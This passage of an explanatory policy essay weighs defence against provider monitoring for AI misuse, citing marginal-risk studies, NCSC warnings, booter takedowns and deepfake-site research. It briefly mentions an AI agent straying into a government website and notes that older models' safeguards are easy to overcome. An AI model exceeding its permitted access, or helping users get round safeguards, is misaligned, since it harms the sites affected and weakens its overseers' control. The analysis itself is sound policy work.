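Researchers call this extra harm marginal risk. For open-weight models, Kapoor and Bommasani (2024) define it in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* as the added risk of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older tools such as web search already allow. They found that most earlier studies of misuse had not clearly measured it. Researchers might show that a model can explain how to make a poison, for instance, without checking whether the same explanation is in a textbook.

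Suppose a scammer cheats 50 people a year by hand and 80 with a chatbot. The chatbot's marginal harm is 30 victims, an increase of 60%. The number of extra victims matters more than the percentage increase. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) illustrates this with causes of death. Heart attacks kill so many people that a 5% rise in those deaths would be far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Likewise, AI that makes ordinary fraud slightly more common could do more damage than AI that doubles a very rare crime.

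The answer also depends on what "without AI" means. If five companies offer models that are equally useful to the scammer, removing one changes nothing, because the scammer can use another. Each company could claim that its own model adds no harm, even though the five together add 30 victims. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that companies might behave recklessly partly because they expect their competitors to. A government deciding whether to make every provider monitor its customers should therefore look at the harm that all the models together add.

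Small improvements at each step of an attack can greatly increase its overall chance of success. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) divides an attack on a computer system into seven steps and looks for the risk that AI adds at each one. As an invented example, a hacker with an 80% chance of succeeding at each step has a 0.8⁷, or about 21%, chance of completing all seven. If AI raises the chance at each step to 90%, the overall chance rises to about 48%. This assumes that the hacker gets one attempt at each step and that success at one step doesn't affect the next.

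Researchers have begun to make more realistic estimates. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) first estimates the risk without AI from attacks ranging from simple deceptive emails to state espionage, and then estimates how much risk AI would add. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes a similar method for hacking and biological misuse, so that outsiders could compare companies' safety limits. Both methods depend on judgement, because nobody has observed the same criminals working with and without AI.

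### The case for relying on defence

The sceptics' best evidence is the British warning of November 2026, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. The agency judged that good security would have prevented nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it had seen. According to Martin, it also thought the tools gave typical hackers "no new capability".

A hospital that installs security updates promptly and deletes unused passwords is safer from hackers whether or not they use AI, and even if they use downloaded models, which no provider can monitor. These measures don't require help from a foreign government or access to private conversations. In most published attacks, AI only assisted a person. *AI Hacking Incidents* classes 197 of its 289 cases this way, and only 25 as ones in which AI worked by itself.

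But the NCSC was describing what good security could prevent. Many organisations do not have good security, and AI can add a great deal of harm there without inventing a new kind of attack. The same officials credited the tools with "an uplift in capability" because they work faster than people, search more thoroughly, learn at once from failures and cost little to run. The agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, said hackers could now find and exploit, at scale, weaknesses that organisations used to tolerate. Attackers may now find a forgotten access key within minutes, when it might once have gone unnoticed for years.

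The agency's forecasts are consistent with this. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to make attackers faster and more efficient without changing their goals. It also forecasts that by 2027 AI tools will almost certainly increase the number of attacks on systems that lack the latest security fixes.

Speed matters because a security update can also show hackers the flaw it fixes. Suppose a hospital takes 30 days to install an update, and hackers need 20 days to work out an attack from it. The hospital is exposed for 10 days. If AI cuts the hackers' work to one day, the hospital is exposed for 29 days. It would have to install the update within 11 days to bring its exposure back down to 10.

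Even installing updates promptly sometimes isn't enough. In Epoch AI's Firefox test, an open-weight model built attacks before the update was available for users to install.

There is less evidence on the number of capable attackers. Johnson quotes Eric Loui of CrowdStrike, who said older free models work well enough for many hackers because the safeguards are easy to overcome. The lone hacktivist's campaign suggests one person can now do more. But nobody has counted how many people could carry out such attacks before AI and how many can now.

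A week after its November warning, the NCSC said the danger had increased further in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published after two AI models had solved the hardest hacking exercise built by Britain's AI Security Institute. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the exercise contained no planted flaw, and that the NCSC told organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and install updates within hours.

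That advice still relies on defence, but a small hospital may be unable to follow it. Hurried updates can also do damage. Johnson notes that widespread repairs of flaws found by AI appear to have contributed to recent outages that concern American policymakers.

### What do people do after a ban?

A banned user can give up, carry on without AI or find another model. Suppose a provider bans 100 hackers, each of whom causes $10,000 of damage a year with AI and would cause $6,000 without it. Twenty give up, 30 carry on without AI and 50 switch to an equally good model. The bans prevent $320,000 of the $1 million in yearly damage (20 × $10,000 + 30 × $4,000), but would prevent none of it if all 100 hackers switched.

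No provider appears to have published how often banned users give up and how often they return. The known cases are discouraging. The life scientists' reseller came back after Anthropic banned it, and when Anthropic shut down one pool of accounts used by Alibaba, the traffic moved to another. But Anthropic chose cases that were notable and new, so users who gave up after a ban were less likely to be included.

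Switching may also mean using a weaker model, since open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones at hacking. A ban may therefore delay a determined hacker even if it doesn't stop them.

#### Police action against attack services

Better measurements exist for older online crime services. Booters are websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, which knock a website or a home connection offline by flooding it with traffic. Unlimited use costs about $20 a month and takes little skill. In December 2022 the FBI and British and Dutch police seized the web addresses of 48 large booters, about half of those then operating. A second round in May 2023 took another 13.

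Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), a team led from the University of Cambridge, measured the results in *Assessing the Aftermath*. They used four sets of attack records covering two years and allowed for long-term trends and seasonal changes. They found that the first round cut attacks worldwide by 20–40% for at most about six weeks, and that the second had no clear effect.

Even the first round prevented only about 2–5% of a year's attacks. It cut attacks by 20–40% for six weeks, which removed as many as normally happen in 1.2 to 2.4 weeks. The true share may be lower, because attacks often decline around Christmas anyway.

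Of the 48 booters, 25 returned, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 booters in the second round came back too. Returning sites got 80–90% fewer visits than before, but the number of attacks recovered, so customers had probably found other services or methods. The police had damaged particular businesses without reducing demand for long. The more lasting changes were that several operators left the market and people on a popular hacking forum became more worried about arrest.

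*DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) found a similar pattern after the FBI took down 15 booters in December 2018. The study covered five months of traffic through an internet exchange and two internet providers, and showed only a temporary fall.

Warning advertisements were cheaper and worked for longer. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google advertisements telling people who searched for booters that the attacks were illegal. Earlier research cited by Vu and colleagues found that attacks on British targets stopped growing for those six months, while attacks on other countries kept rising. The campaign cost a few thousand pounds, and its effect disappeared soon after the advertisements stopped. Similar advertisements elsewhere in Europe had mixed results.

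AI providers could try something similar by showing a legal warning to users whose requests look like the start of an attack. The warning would probably work better on curious teenagers than on professional gangs.

#### Deepfake websites

The closest evidence on AI misuse comes from sexual deepfakes, fake sexual images or videos of real people. On 28 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish them without consent. A week later MrDeepfakes, one of the best-known sites for sexual deepfakes, closed after losing a service provider.

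*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tracked three other websites for 48 weeks. It used activity in each site's other pornography sections to estimate how much deepfake activity there would have been without the vote and the closure.

Activity rose above the estimate on all three sites. One had about 737 extra posts a week in its deepfake section. Another had about 103 extra posts labelled as AI-generated but showed no clear change in two other categories. The message board 4chan had about 3,294 extra posts a week in a section used mainly to request deepfakes.

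The results are good evidence that the vote and the closure did not reduce deepfakes on these sites, but weaker evidence that users moved there from MrDeepfakes. MrDeepfakes had about 48,700 posts in seven years, or roughly 134 a week, far below the increase on the first site alone. The first site's growth also began in March, before the vote. Better AI tools probably explain part of the rise, and a comparison with ordinary pornography would not remove their effect. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro also found no sign that the three sites were taking images down, so the study can't show what strict enforcement would do.

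Monitoring may prevent a larger share of accidental harm than of deliberate harm, because in an accident nobody is trying to get around the ban. When OpenAI stops an agent that has strayed into a government website, there is no criminal who will switch to another model to continue.

### Which is the better use of money?

Suppose a country has 5,000 computer break-ins a year, and hackers use AI in 1,000 of them. The country can spend the same sum on monitoring, which would prevent 10% of the AI-assisted break-ins, or on faster security updates, which would prevent 5% of all break-ins. Monitoring would prevent 100 break-ins and updates would prevent 250. If hackers used AI in 4,000 of the 5,000, monitoring would prevent 400, more than updates. At these invented rates, the two options would prevent the same number if hackers used AI in half of all break-ins.

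The example leaves out one advantage of monitoring. Updates prevent only break-ins, while a provider's monitoring team may also catch fraud, surveillance and weapons research.

NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving organisations exposed and calls for urgent investment in cyber defence. According to The Record, the British agency's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, has told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates as AI uncovers many old flaws at once.

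| Harm | Main defence | Where defence falls short | What monitoring can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-ins | Faster updates and fewer systems online | Unknown flaws; organisations that can't update quickly | Early warning to other targets |
| Fraud | Banks delay or question unusual payments | Small payments; victims who insist on paying | Links between victims of one scammer |
| Biological weapons | DNA makers screen orders | Makers that don't screen; people who make their own DNA | Signs of planning before anyone places an order |
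| Sexual images | Websites remove them | People may already have seen and saved them | A chance to block the image before it exists |
| Surveillance of exiles | Exiles secure their accounts | Public posts and protests remain visible | Warnings to the people targeted |
| Accidents by AI agents | Website owners secure their systems | Owners may not know an agent got in | A chance to stop the agent |

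Defending the targets of break-ins and fraud can replace much of the monitoring. A bank can question a suspicious transfer without knowing whether a person or a chatbot wrote the messages that led to it. If the bank stops the payment, the victim keeps the money even if nobody identifies the scammer.

Defences against fake sexual images usually come too late. A person whose photograph is on a school website can't install a software update to prevent its misuse, and removing a fake image from one site doesn't remove the copies elsewhere. Monitoring helps only if the person making the image uses a provider that checks requests.

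The case for funding both AI monitoring and DNA screening is strongest for biological weapons. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous viruses, which creates an obstacle even for someone who got instructions from a downloaded model. But a single missed order could contribute to an outbreak that kills many people. If screening misses 10% of dangerous orders, and monitoring independently misses half of the people planning to place them, only 5% of the planned orders would get past both.

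### Where the two sides disagree

Few experts would rely on only one approach. David Chismon, one of the NCSC officials who stressed good security, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet mature. Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at the US National Security Agency, is more hopeful about the long term. He compares the coming years to a forest fire that does widespread damage but also clears away old, insecure systems. He may prove right about the economy as a whole, but people whose medical records leak in the meantime will not get their privacy back.

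Pundyk and colleagues at the Citizen Lab want AI companies to monitor more closely for surveillance of exiles. Papadatos of SaferAI and Delangue of Hugging Face disagree about whether defenders can keep up with attackers.

This dispute overlaps with the debate over open-weight models, because releasing a model's weights ends the provider's monitoring. CSET collected statements from both sides after an American government order in October 2023. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher, thought closed systems controlling what people read and watch were more dangerous than misuse of open ones. Andrew Ng, another AI researcher, warned that licensing would slow innovation. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, argued that some future models might be too dangerous to release, and David Evan Harris argued that nobody could yet contain the risks of unsecured AI.

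Some of these disagreements are about facts. Experiments could compare people working with and without AI, and providers could publish how many banned users return. CSET observes that while such facts remain uncertain, people tend to rely on the risks or benefits they already care about most. People may also be thinking about different periods, so someone can support releasing today's models but oppose releasing much stronger ones later.

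Even with better data, people could disagree about monitoring. Suppose everyone agreed that a scheme would prevent 100 frauds a year and require software to scan 10 million people's conversations. They could still disagree about whether to adopt it, because some care more about privacy and others care more about the victims. They might also disagree about who should pay. Relying on defence leaves much of the cost with hospitals, banks and other possible victims, some of whom have never used AI, while monitoring puts more of it on AI companies and their customers.
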